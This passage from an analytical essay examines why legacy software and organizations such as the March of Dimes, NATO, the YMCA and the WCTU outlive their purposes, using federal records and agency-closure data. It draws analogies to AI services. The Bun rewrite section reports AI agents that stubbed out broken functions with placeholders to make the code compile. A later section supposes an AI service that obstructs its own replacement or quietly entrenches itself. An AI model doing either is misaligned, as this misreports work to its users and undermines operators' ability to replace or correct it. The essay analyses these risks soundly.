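The US Department of Agriculture handles payroll for itself and other agencies with a program that dates from 1983. According to GAO's *Information Technology*, a July 2025 review of old federal systems, the program has 85,000 users and costs $103.8 million a year to run, and the department plans to retire it by 2031. The program survives because payroll offices and other programs rely on it, even though it has no motives and does nothing to resist replacement.

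Old software like this that is still in use is called a *legacy system*. Legacy systems are the clearest examples of *lock-in*, where replacing something would take its users more money or effort than keeping it, even if a better alternative exists.

### How dependence builds

One example is the database system at the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits. The agency wrote the system, called MADAM, in the 1980s, partly in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. According to RSN's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a repost of a *Wired* article, the agency has not substantially updated its core systems since then. Any new program that needs the agency's records has to work with the way MADAM stores them.

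Other programs then come to depend on the old ones. The SSA has more than 4,000 technical systems, and nobody outside the agency seems to know how many of them use COBOL. A replacement has to work with every system that uses COBOL, or someone has to change those systems too.

The code also contains rules that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Congress changes benefit law, programmers adjust the code, and years later the code may be the only record of why a particular widow's pension is the amount it is. In Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025), an IT consultant who works on such upgrades compares them to archaeology.

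Finally, the people who understand the code leave. Klopp, then the SSA's chief information officer, told Congress that the agency relied mainly on staff who had developed its systems more than 30 years earlier and were now retiring.

These problems make each other worse. When the only person who knows some of the system's rules retires, her successors are afraid to touch that part of the code, so they add new features in separate programs around it. This gives the old system more connections, even if nobody involved likes it.

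### The upkeep and the replacement

Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year to run an old system. A new one would cost $60 million to build and $4 million a year to run. There is a 30% chance that the project fails, in which case the agency loses the $60 million and still has the old system. The expected saving is therefore 70% of $6 million, or $4.2 million a year, and recovering the $60 million would take about 14 years.

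Waiting to replace the system doesn't help. Suppose that each year upkeep rises by $0.5 million as experts retire, and the cost of replacement rises by $5 million as more programs connect to the system.

| Year | Yearly upkeep | Cost of replacement | Years for expected savings to cover the cost, at that year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $60 million | 14 |
| 10 | $15 million | $110 million | 14 |
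| 20 | $20 million | $160 million | 14 |

Upkeep doubles in twenty years, but the case for replacement looks no better than at the start. In every year, keeping the old system is much cheaper than replacing it. An official who foresaw the rising bills would expect to recover the cost in about 11 years and should start replacing the system at once. But few officials stay in a post that long or have budgets that run that far ahead.

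Old software is therefore safest when everyone in charge of it thinks only about this year. The length of the goal had the opposite effect on the water laboratory, whose director had a reason to protect it only if the goal covered several years.

### The keyboard and the critics

The economic historian Paul David made lock-in famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because most offices had it, and offices bought it because most typists knew it. Offices kept QWERTY even though David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within days.

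In a 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how chance can determine which of two competing systems everyone adopts. Suppose offices choose between payroll systems A and B, one after another. Half prefer A by 3 points and half prefer B by 3 points, and each system gains 1 point for every office already using it, since it becomes easier to hire people who know it. Once A is four offices ahead, even an office that prefers B does better with A, so every later office chooses A. If B gained 2 points per office instead, it would be better for everyone once enough offices used it, but A would still win if the first four offices happened to prefer A.

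Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to both the example and the conclusion. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the Navy's tests were badly designed, that August Dvorak was a Navy expert on such studies at the time, and that a 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining. They later argued that staying with a worse technology is a mistake only if people knew of a better one and could have switched for less than the improvement was worth.

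Their argument applies well to old software. The agency in the example would be right to keep its old system if it needed the system for only ten more years. An outsider might think the agency was stubborn or captured by its staff, even though it had based its decision on a sound calculation.

### Sixty-year-old systems

For its 2025 review, GAO asked 24 federal agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernize. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, security risk and operating costs, and picked the 11 with the worst scores. These were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could fix only by modernizing. GAO had published a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of them.

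The oldest of the 11 has managed defense contracts since 1964. In March 2000 the Department of Defense announced that it would retire the system in October 2002, but the technology of the time couldn't handle the system's complex functions. The department wrote another plan in 2015 and never funded it. Running the system costs at least $8.7 million a year. Modernizing it would cost $60–90 million and save $0.87–2.6 million a year, so it would take 23 to 103 years to pay for itself. Security and the shortage of programmers are better reasons to replace the system. The team that maintains it has an average age of over 60.

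Officials at the agencies that use this system asked for money to modernize it, but the money went to other priorities. Their request doesn't fit very well with a simple theory that agencies maximize their budgets, because a successful project would have lowered the yearly cost of running the system. However, the project would first have brought in $60–90 million.

Attempts to replace old software can also fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts, and in 2023 it temporarily paused the fourth after complaints from veterans and clinicians. Savings from modernization have also been slow to arrive. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven of them had saved a total of $13.5 million, although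 24 were expected to save $1.06 billion eventually.

### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has been trying to replace its COBOL code for years. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2017) counted more than 60 million lines of it and described the agency's systems as increasingly difficult and expensive to maintain. That October the agency began a five-year plan to replace its core systems. Its chief information officer predicted that the old software would be "substantially gone" by 2022 (FedScoop, *Social Security's legacy software will be 'substantially gone' by 2022, CIO says*).

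The agency then revised the plan after the pandemic pushed it toward online services. Ernst & Young auditors reported in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) that the agency still had no approved strategy for modernizing or retiring its old systems. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, planned to move all of the agency's systems off COBOL within months. PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language* summarizes that plan and the earlier one that stalled.

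Old systems can also hold up other changes. The Social Security Administration explains in its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* that it will build many of the changes auditors have asked for into its new systems rather than the old ones, so those changes have to wait for the replacement. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the agency had carried out none of the three recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, and listed managing IT spending among the areas that need attention.

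But the agency's software is in better shape than its age suggests. The three SSA systems in the 2025 review were 39, 43 and 50 years old, yet none was among the worst 11. They ran on hardware no more than four years old, their suppliers still supported them, and they had no known security weaknesses that only modernization would fix.

### Who defends the old system

Vendors have a stake in keeping such software in use. IBM, Dell and Leidos receive hundreds of millions of dollars to build and maintain the SSA's technology, according to MS NOW's *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration*, an opinion piece predicting that DOGE's plan will fail. Investors seem to think lock-in is valuable to IBM. TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work* reports that IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic announced that its tools could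 do much of the work of understanding old COBOL.

Maintainers are harder to judge. The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* was written by anonymous current and former federal technologists, who point out that the SSA's code changes every year along with the law. They suspected DOGE of wanting a system it could control completely. People who know an old system well become less valuable when it is replaced, but these writers had worked on modernizing such systems, so they had no general reason to oppose replacement.

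The public is the largest group with something to lose. The SSA paid $1.3 trillion to 70 million people in 2023, and a missed payment could leave some of them unable to pay their rent. Their self-interest is a good reason to be careful.

People who defend old systems out of self-interest can still be right, and the record at Veterans Affairs supports their warning that big replacements often fail. Critics of old systems have stakes too, since Anthropic sells the tools that would replace them. The best evidence that self-interest isn't the main reason old systems survive is that managers at the SSA and the Department of Defense have spent years trying to replace theirs, which are still running. Managers seeking bigger budgets might have been expected to protect those systems.

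### Half a million lines in eleven days

Moving software to a new language may now take much less work than it used to. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He thought a manual rewrite would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other work. The realistic alternative was to leave the code in Zig and keep fixing the same kinds of bugs.

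In May 2026, Sumner translated the code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, using AI agents that would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He spent three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had it write a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected it. The first full draft didn't run, and sorting out how its parts depended on each other exposed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they at first replaced broken functions with placeholders, so he changed the instructions.

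He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's existing tests. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. For example, the old code had ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, and the new code crashed on it. Nobody had listed ignoring the byte as a feature, but the team had to restore that behavior.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so he has a reason to present the result favorably. But some of what he reports can be checked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of hundreds of Rust files from the new Bun. Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, recalls Sumner in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* as a beginner who took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If that is fair, some of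 Bun's bugs may have come from how its early code was written, and a cheap rewrite could be more useful for badly built systems than for good ones.

At Bun's price per line, translating the SSA's 60 million lines of COBOL would cost only about $18 million. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because Bun had a team that knew the code and more than a million automatic checks that worked regardless of the program's language. The SSA would have to create comparable checks, perhaps by running the old and new systems side by side and comparing every payment. That would reproduce the old system's mistakes along with its rules, and it would miss any rule the test cases didn't trigger.

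Even so, if the replacement in the earlier example cost $6 million instead of $60 million, the expected savings would cover it in under a year and a half, with the same 30% chance of failure. In a comment that Willison quoted, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto said that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but increasingly are not.

Bun is no longer locked in to Zig. The companies that build on Bun depend on what it does, which Sumner deliberately kept the same. Bun as a product is probably more secure now that its old code is gone.

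### The return of GPT-4o

An AI product can also outlast its maker's plans for it. Protests brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after OpenAI removed it and other older models on August 7, 2025, the day of GPT-5's release. OpenAI thought people no longer had to choose between models because GPT-5 would automatically adjust how much computing it used for each question.

Some of the protesters had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back and conceded that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people.

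OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on January 29, 2026, and removed it on February 13. It said nearly everyone had moved to newer models, which now let users adjust warmth and style. The share of users who still chose GPT-4o each day, 0.1%, is a poor measure of attachment to it, because most ChatGPT users had free accounts that didn't offer it.

Bun's users barely noticed its new code because it behaved like the old code, whereas people complained that GPT-5 behaved differently from GPT-4o. A replacement that scores better on tests doesn't remove this kind of dependence on a model's behavior, but one that imitates the old model more closely might.

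GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months, whereas the Pentagon's contract system has stayed in use more than two decades past its 2002 retirement date. OpenAI could decide alone to remove the model from ChatGPT, and each user could switch to another model without waiting for anyone else. Software that calls a model automatically is harder to switch, because its developers have to retest everything. OpenAI left GPT-4o available to those developers for the time being when it removed the model from ChatGPT.

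### Persistence without a drive

Lock-in can happen even when no member of an organization has a personal stake in its survival, so replacing every member with a program would not remove it. A hospital that schedules operations with an AI service for ten years may end up with no staff who remember how to do it by hand. The service would then be very hard to switch off, even if, like a payroll program, it had no concern for its own future. The cost of maintaining it could also rise every year, and anyone who looked only at the budget might conclude that the service was seeking growth.

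Lock-in is therefore good evidence that a system can persist and absorb more money without wanting to, which is close to what Drexler means by a tropism. But it is poor evidence that a system of AI services would have instrumental drives. The Pentagon's contract system did nothing to prevent its retirement in 2002, and the Zig version of Bun did nothing to obstruct the Rust one. An organization with a drive to survive would probably act in advance, for example by lobbying against the replacement project or hiding information the project needs.

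A cheap replacement that does the same job is therefore a useful test. Users who stay only because of lock-in will switch to it, but a system that protects itself will obstruct the switch. The result is harder to interpret if the AI service also chooses the file formats, writes the connecting programs and keeps the documentation, because it could then make itself harder to replace through ordinary technical decisions. Its operators would have to find out whether each decision was good engineering.

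## What organizations did when their mission ended

The end of an organization's mission can show why its members stayed. Members who cared only about the cause would disband, while those who wanted to keep their posts or each other's company would look for a reason to go on. The sociologist David Sills used the term *goal succession* for when an organization adopts a new mission after achieving or losing its old one. Unlike in goal displacement, someone chooses the new purpose.

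### Organizations that found new work

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The comedian Eddie Cantor named its fundraising drive the March of Dimes. According to the charity's own history, volunteers helped patients for the next 17 years while the foundation paid for research on a vaccine. In April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and, according to Time, fewer than 1,000 new ones by 1962.

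In 1958 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, a former law partner of Roosevelt's, announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. Birth defects became its main work. The foundation officially took the name of its campaign in 1979 (Vigue, *March of Dimes begins*, 2022).

O'Connor drew no salary in the polio years, but he had led one of the country's biggest charities for two decades and would have had to give that up. His paid staff would have lost their jobs. The volunteers in some 3,000 local chapters had much less at stake. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* raises the question of what becomes of volunteers' energy once they have done the job. Sills took up that question in *The Volunteers* (1957). He found that relatively few had joined because of their own experience of polio. More had joined because a friend asked them,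 or because they thought that good citizens should help with something. Sills concluded that such people could work for another cause, and he published this a year before O'Connor's announcement, without knowing the outcome.

The mission had not completely ended. In January 1960 Eleanor Roosevelt defended the change in a newspaper column, now in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960). She pointed out that polio still occurred among people who had skipped their three shots, and that earlier patients would need care for a long time. This was a good reason to keep the foundation open but not to start on birth defects, since the chapters could have looked after their patients and shrunk as the need did.

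People who cared only about children's health could still have favored the change to birth defects, because a working fundraising network is hard to build. Suppose the old network raises $20 million a year. A new charity for birth defects raises $2 million in its first year and $2 million more each year after that, for a total of $110 million over ten years. The old network would raise more than that if it kept just over 55% of its income after changing its cause. The mission account therefore also predicts goal succession, as long as the members' real mission was broader than the one in the charity's name.

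O'Connor could instead have handed the chapters and mailing lists to a charity that already worked with disabled children. Through the 1940s and 1950s, he had refused to let the foundation join the drives in which local charities raised money together. This looks much like the desire for turf that James Q. Wilson saw in government agencies.

NATO's members made a similar choice after 1991. Twelve countries had formed the alliance in 1949, mainly to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The rival Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. Many international relations theorists expected the alliance to fade once the threat was gone.

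The political scientist Celeste Wallander explained NATO's survival in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000) by distinguishing two kinds of asset. Some served only one purpose, such as plans for stopping Soviet tanks in Germany. Others, such as a shared command, common procedures and the habit of consulting before acting, would be useful in almost any joint operation. By the end of 1995, the alliance was leading a force of about 60,000 in Bosnia, a task nobody had in mind when it was founded in 1949. Her argument is the same as the one about the charity's fundraising network, with governments in place of donors.

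In *NATO's Persistence after the Cold War* (1996), Robert McCalla argued that the balance of power could not by itself explain why NATO survived the end of the Cold War, and that theories about organizations and institutions were also needed. Officials at NATO's headquarters had careers to protect and proposed new tasks. But every member government had a veto, so the officials could not have kept the alliance going by themselves. The United States wanted to keep its influence in Europe, Germany's neighbors were glad to see German forces inside a joint command, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia soon asked to join.

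The Warsaw Pact also had a joint command, but that didn't keep it together, because most of its members had been longing to leave. NATO survived but did not grow in every respect. The number of American troops in Europe fell from about 300,000 to about 100,000 within a few years. NATO's case therefore shows a tendency to seek survival, but not resources.

### The YMCA and its paying members

It is hard to say when the YMCA's mission ended or who ended it. Young Protestants founded the Young Men's Christian Association in London in 1844 to win other young men to their faith. According to *Will Y Recover Its Gospel*, a 1957 editorial in Christianity Today, nine of the twelve founders belonged to free churches (Protestant churches outside the Church of England). The American associations long allowed only members of evangelical churches to vote. They also built gymnasiums, swimming pools, libraries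 and cheap bedrooms to attract young men who would not have come for a prayer meeting. By the middle of the 20th century, most people went there for the gymnasium or the pool.

The sociologists Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton traced this change in *From Evangelism to General Service* (1963) and explained it by four features:

- The YMCA depended on people who paid for its services.
- It was a federation, so each local association could try something new without asking the others.
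- Its local managers, called secretaries, had no strong doctrine of their own and answered to a board of local laymen.
- Its official aim had become the development of character, which could justify almost any respectable activity.

Suppose the secretary of an association in 1900 has a full swimming class and a half-empty Bible class, and needs money to repair the roof, so he adds a second swimming class. He may be devout and never decide that religion matters less, and the secretary in the next town may copy him because he needs repair money too. After forty years of such decisions, the association has become an organization that runs pools. Each secretary has a small personal stake, since his board could dismiss him if the accounts looked bad, but the direction of the change depends on what members will pay for.

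Of these cases, the YMCA therefore best supports the explanation based on outside pressure. It also comes closest to a change that bounded members produced without a plan. The TVA is a weaker example of this because its leaders had chosen their partners.

Some people have since tried to reverse it. The Christian Century describes one YMCA whose head hired a minister to restore a chaplaincy that had been gone for decades. In Bridgespan's *Reinvigorating the YMCA's National Network*, Neil Nicoll, a former national president, recalls that the association began as a small movement for young men moving from farms to cities. He encountered inertia and volunteer leaders who resisted merging their local associations. Those volunteers had no salary to lose, but they evidently minded losing the association they had helped to run, a motive that any theory based only on pay would leave out.

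### Members who stayed after the defeat

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) faced the end of its mission twice. Women who had prayed outside saloons to shut them down founded it as a national body in 1874. The WCTU achieved its goal in 1919, when the Eighteenth Amendment banned the sale of alcohol across the United States, but it did not disband. It spent the 1920s fighting bootleggers, and in 1933 the country repealed the ban.

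The leaders could easily have taken up other causes. *Have You Heard the Tramping of the New Crusade?* (Rollins 2005), a study of the organization around 2000, recounts that its 19th-century president Frances Willard had a "Do Everything" policy. Members campaigned for votes for women, against child labor and for vegetarianism, and by 1892 nearly 150,000 of them paid dues. After Repeal, the leaders held on to total abstinence and looked for women who still believed in it. They found them further down the social scale, mostly among religious conservatives. *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (Gusfield 1955) traced the occupations and standing of local leaders from 1885 to 1950 and showed the same decline in social standing. The organization had once spoken for the dominant social classes, but it came to express indignation at the way the upper middle class lived. This is roughly the reverse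 of goal succession, because the leaders kept the mission and changed the members.

This fits the mission account better than it may seem to. JSTOR Daily's *The Forgotten Temperance Movement of the 1950s* reports that in polls from the 1930s to the mid-1950s, a third of Americans still wanted national prohibition back. A House committee that considered an anti-liquor bill in the early 1950s received more than 200,000 letters from Methodists. A committed member in 1950 had lost, but she could reasonably think her side might win again.

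This is harder to say of the members Rollins met. About 8,000 women paid dues in 2000, and 4,400 in 2004. The national office had three paid posts, so very few people depended on the organization for income. The organization honored restaurants that served no alcohol, including McDonald's and Taco Bell, whose business had never involved selling it. The national president was recruiting Christian women over 45. A state president and her recruitment officer said they didn't want mostly young women, and added, "We like it the way it is."

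Rollins attributes their persistence to religion, the members' age, ritual, and the lack of any other group that opposed alcohol on the same moral grounds. Local meetings ended around a kitchen table with snacks and talk about recipes and grandchildren. Members had a personal stake in these gatherings, but it gave them no reason to seek growth and very little reason to find a new mission.

The Townsend movement lost its mission more gradually. In September 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who would retire and spend the money within 30 days. *The Townsend Plan Movement*, from the Social Security Administration, cites an estimate by economists that this would take half of the nation's income. The plan was still very popular. Two years later there were 7,000 Townsend clubs with 1.5 million members, according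 to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan* reports a claim of more than 3.5 million members in 1936, so neither number is reliable.

Congress passed a much smaller pension than Townsend had proposed in 1935, and increased it sharply in 1950. The war also took members away. Time reported that Townsend was back in Long Beach, trying to rally his followers, when up to 40% of the club members there and in San Diego had gone back to work as clerks, guards and packers.

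Sheldon Messinger, a sociologist, studied what was left of the Townsend movement in 1955. Membership had fallen by more than 97% since 1936. The leaders had turned much of their effort from changing the law to keeping the clubs going, and the movement sold vitamins under Townsend's name. Club evenings were mostly for playing cards and socializing. Messinger's study made the movement a standard example of an organization whose activities outlive its purpose, but the social activities began before the decline. The *Townsend Plan* entry credits Robert Clements, who built up the organization, with using card parties, quilting bees and raffles to draw people to meetings from the start. Members therefore already had another reason to meet when the original one was gone.

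Clements had the clearest personal stake of anyone in these cases. Time reported that he told a House committee he had drawn $12,585 in salaries and dividends in 1935 from the movement and the publishing company he owned with Townsend, many times an ordinary worker's wages. He left in 1936. Townsend led the movement until he died in 1960, so it lasted more than two decades without the man who seems to have made the most money from it.

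### Bodies that closed

Union veterans of the Civil War founded the Grand Army of the Republic in 1866, and it had about 410,000 members in 1890. Its members lobbied for pensions, which took up more than a quarter of all federal spending between 1880 and 1910. But it admitted only men who had served the Union in the Civil War. Veterans of the war with Spain formed their own groups, and the sons of Union veterans had a separate society. Six members of the Grand Army attended its last national meeting in 1949, and the organization ended in 1956 when its last member, Albert Woolson, died.

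The members gave up little by letting the organization end, since their pensions came from the Treasury and would continue without it. They might have lost something by admitting younger members, because a new majority would have had other wars to remember. They worked hard to obtain resources but did hardly anything to keep the organization going, so an organization's members can seek resources without seeking its survival.

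The Atlantic Philanthropies closed on a schedule, although its work on health, education and human rights was far from finished. Chuck Feeney, who had made a fortune from duty-free shops, set up the foundation in 1982 and gave it nearly all his wealth. He wanted to see the money used while he was alive. In 2002 the board committed to spending everything, the staff made their last grants in 2016, and the foundation shut in 2020 after giving away about $8 billion. Employees had good salaries and interesting jobs, so on the self-interest account they should have campaigned for an extension, but if they did, they failed. They had many years' notice and no outside donor to turn to.

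The World Health Organization's smallpox programme is the closest example of an organization whose members simply completed its mission. It began an intensified campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. By then the campaign's director, the American doctor D. A. Henderson, had become dean of a school of public health. Most of the vaccinators worked for their own countries' health services, and most of the foreign staff were on temporary assignments, so few people were left without a job when the campaign ended.

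Unlike O'Connor, the WHO handed over what it had built. Its general programme of childhood vaccination, begun in 1974, drew on the smallpox campaign's methods and some of its people. But two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, kept stocks of the virus, and governments have repeatedly postponed decisions to destroy them on the grounds that scientists might still need the virus for research.

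### What separates the two groups

| Body | Paid staff | Skills and assets useful elsewhere | Source of money | Rule that set an end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March of Dimes | Many | Yes | Public donations | None | New mission |
| NATO | Many | Yes | Member governments | None | New tasks |
| YMCA | Many | Yes | Members' fees | None | Gradual change of purpose |
| WCTU | Very few | Some | Dues and gifts | None | Same mission, far fewer members |
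| Townsend clubs | Some | Some | Dues and sales | None | Social activities, then decline |
| Grand Army of the Republic | Few | Few | Dues | Civil War veterans only | Closed 1956 |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | Many | Yes | One founder | Spend everything | Closed 2020 |
| WHO smallpox programme | Few permanent | Yes | WHO and governments | No cases left | Wound down after 1980 |

The number of paid staff doesn't explain which organizations closed. Atlantic had many staff and closed, while the WCTU had three national posts and still exists. Staff do seem to affect how an organization can survive. The three organizations with many employees and no set end all found new work, whereas the two that depended mainly on their members continued familiar activities and shrank.

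Transferable skills make it easier for an organization to adopt a new mission, but they also give its members less need for it to do so. O'Connor could move his fundraisers to another disease, while Henderson's vaccinators could leave for other jobs. General-purpose AI services would probably be more like the vaccinators. An operator can switch a program from scheduling vaccinations to scheduling bus repairs the same afternoon, and nobody has to preserve the old system to keep the skill.

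In all eight cases, the organization lasted as long as somebody would pay for it, and it became whatever the payers would support. This supports the explanation based on outside resources more than the others, but partly for the trivial reason that no organization can carry on without money. That explanation also doesn't tell us why O'Connor looked for new support and Feeney's board did not.

Only the column for rules that set an end matches the outcomes. All three organizations that closed had such a rule, and none of the others did. This doesn't show that a closing rule is enough to stop an organization from outliving its purpose, because members can change a rule, as the American YMCAs did when they dropped their religious test for voting. Feeney's board could have voted to keep some of the money, and didn't, so its rule may have worked only because the people in charge already wanted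 to close. The rule did settle the matter early, before employees or grant recipients had much reason to organize against closing.

The simplest version of the mission account predicts that all eight organizations would close, but only three did. A version with broader missions also explains the March of Dimes and arguably NATO, as well as the WCTU for at least twenty years after Repeal. Pay explains the outcomes no better than the simplest version does, because two of the organizations that stayed open had little pay to offer and one that closed had a lot. The recurring motive is attachment to a particular organization, whether as its leader, like O'Connor, or as a member who enjoys the meetings. AI services wouldn't have this attachment unless their training or instructions gave it to them.

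The YMCA's drift didn't depend on attachment, though, and its mechanism would carry over to AI services quite easily. Suppose a city pays for a tutoring service to teach immigrants English and measures its success by how many people come back each week. Many return for help with tax forms, so the programs that allocate computing time give more of it to tax forms. Five years later the service does little else, and when the city no longer needs English lessons, the service has a full schedule and many users who want it to stay. This doesn't require any program to have a stake in the service's survival. If the city had measured how many people learned English, the service would have been much less likely to drift.

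### How much eight cases can show

These eight cases are not a random sample. Sociologists in the 1950s and 1960s picked the WCTU, the Townsend clubs, the YMCA and the March of Dimes largely because something interesting had happened to their goals. Organizations that finish a job and close are harder to study because they leave few people to interview and often no archive.

This can greatly distort the apparent rate of goal succession. Suppose 100 organizations complete their missions, and 70 close while 30 find new work. If researchers write about ten of the 30 and two of the 70, then 83% of the published cases concern goal succession, though it happened only 30% of the time. The three closures in the table don't correct for this, because they were also included as well-known examples. The five-to-three split is therefore not evidence of how often organizations outlive their missions.

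The match between closing rules and closure is also weaker evidence than it looks. A feature assigned to the eight bodies by coin toss would separate the three that closed from the other five about once in 128 tries. But anyone who already knows the outcomes can think of many features, such as size, country, religion or the founder's age, and report the one that fits. With about 90 unrelated features to try, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 50%. Some entries are also debatable. "No cases left" is more a target than a rule, and the March of Dimes had a target just as clear until O'Connor replaced it.

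The Grand Army and the American Legion allow a closer comparison, between two veterans' organizations. American veterans of the First World War founded the Legion in 1919, with a membership rule about as narrow as the Grand Army's. In 1942 they changed the rule to admit men serving in the Second World War, and the Legion is still one of the largest veterans' organizations in the country. Both groups did much the same things and lobbied hard for benefits, so the rule about new members probably explains much of why the Legion outlasted the Grand Army. It doesn't explain why only the Legion changed its rule. Most Legion members were in their forties in 1942 and could expect to be active for decades. The youngest Grand Army members were around 70 by 1919, when the country next had a large new generation of veterans.

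## How long agencies, firms and temporary bodies last

To find out how common survival is, someone has to list every organization of a certain kind, not just eight well-known ones, and count how many closed. All four explanations assume that organizations are hard to close, so if most agencies disappeared within a few years, there would be little to explain.

### Two counts of American agencies

The best-known early count is in the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman found that 148 (85%) of the 175 organizations inside the main executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973.

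David Lewis, another political scientist, got nearly the opposite result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He listed the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of 426 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis's agencies could have existed for anywhere from one to fifty years, so a yearly closure rate is a fairer comparison. His records show 251 closures over a combined 6,550 years of agency life, or about 3.8% a year. Kaufman's figures give about 0.3% a year. If those rates held steady, half of Lewis's agencies would be gone after about 18 years, and half of Kaufman's after about two centuries.

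Much of the gap probably comes from how the two men made their lists. Kaufman began with agencies that existed in 1923. Some were very old, such as the Customs Service, founded in 1789, and the fragile agencies of the 19th century had closed by then. His comparison also misses any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Lewis reports Kaufman's result as 27 closures among 421 agencies, or 6%. The 421 appear to be the 175 agencies of 1923 plus 246 newer ones that were listed because they still existed in 1973, so none of the 246 could have counted as closed. The fairer figure is 27 of 175, or 15%.

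Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments. Lewis included independent agencies, and he cites research suggesting that regulators have a friendlier environment inside a department than outside one.

The counts also depend on how a study defines the end of an agency. Lewis doesn't count an agency as ended if only its name or department changes. He does if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff carry on with some of the same work. In 1995, for example, a new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The same majority abolished the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

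The Federal Energy Administration is another agency whose lifespan is hard to measure. The government set it up in rudimentary form in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that an agency meant to last a couple of years had found a permanent purpose in protecting the country from future embargoes. In 1977 Congress merged it into the new Department of Energy. A count like Lewis's would probably give it a lifespan of about four years, although many of its staff and duties carried on in the new department.

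Lewis's figure is the better guide to how long a typical new agency lasts, because Kaufman's describes bureaus that were already well established. Neither figure measures how long an agency's work lasts. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it, so a closed agency's functions usually pass to another agency, though its head loses the post. This fits the explanation that users depend on the service, since they may not care which agency provides it.

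### What predicts closure

Lewis argues that politics is one of the main causes of closure, because opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation try to abolish it once they have power. In 1953, for example, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Its forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community, which touched on race, had angered Southern conservatives. Officials who cared only about the bureau's survival would have kept quiet about both.

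Lewis estimated how each condition changes the risk that an agency will end in a given year, holding the others constant:

| Condition | Yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| The president is not from the party that held the White House when the agency began | 67% higher |
| One party controls both Congress and the White House | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
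| Its founders meant it to be temporary | More than three times as high |
| Congress created it by law, rather than a president or department by order | About half as high |
| It has its own line in the federal budget | No clear difference |

The risk more than triples when an agency created under one party's full control comes under the full control of the other.

The last row is a problem for any theory in which agencies grow to survive. Lewis used a budget line as a rough sign of size and also tried the agency's first budget, and neither made a clear difference to how long agencies lasted. These measures don't show whether later growth protects an agency, but there is no sign that starting out large does.

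Downs claimed that bureaus become safer as they age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this with 395 of the agencies in Lewis's data. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare pieces of bad news, such as a scandal. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have heard enough. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as politicians identify the bad agencies, and fall once most of those have been closed. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated savings and loan associations, and Congress abolished it in 1989 after hundreds of them failed during the 1980s.

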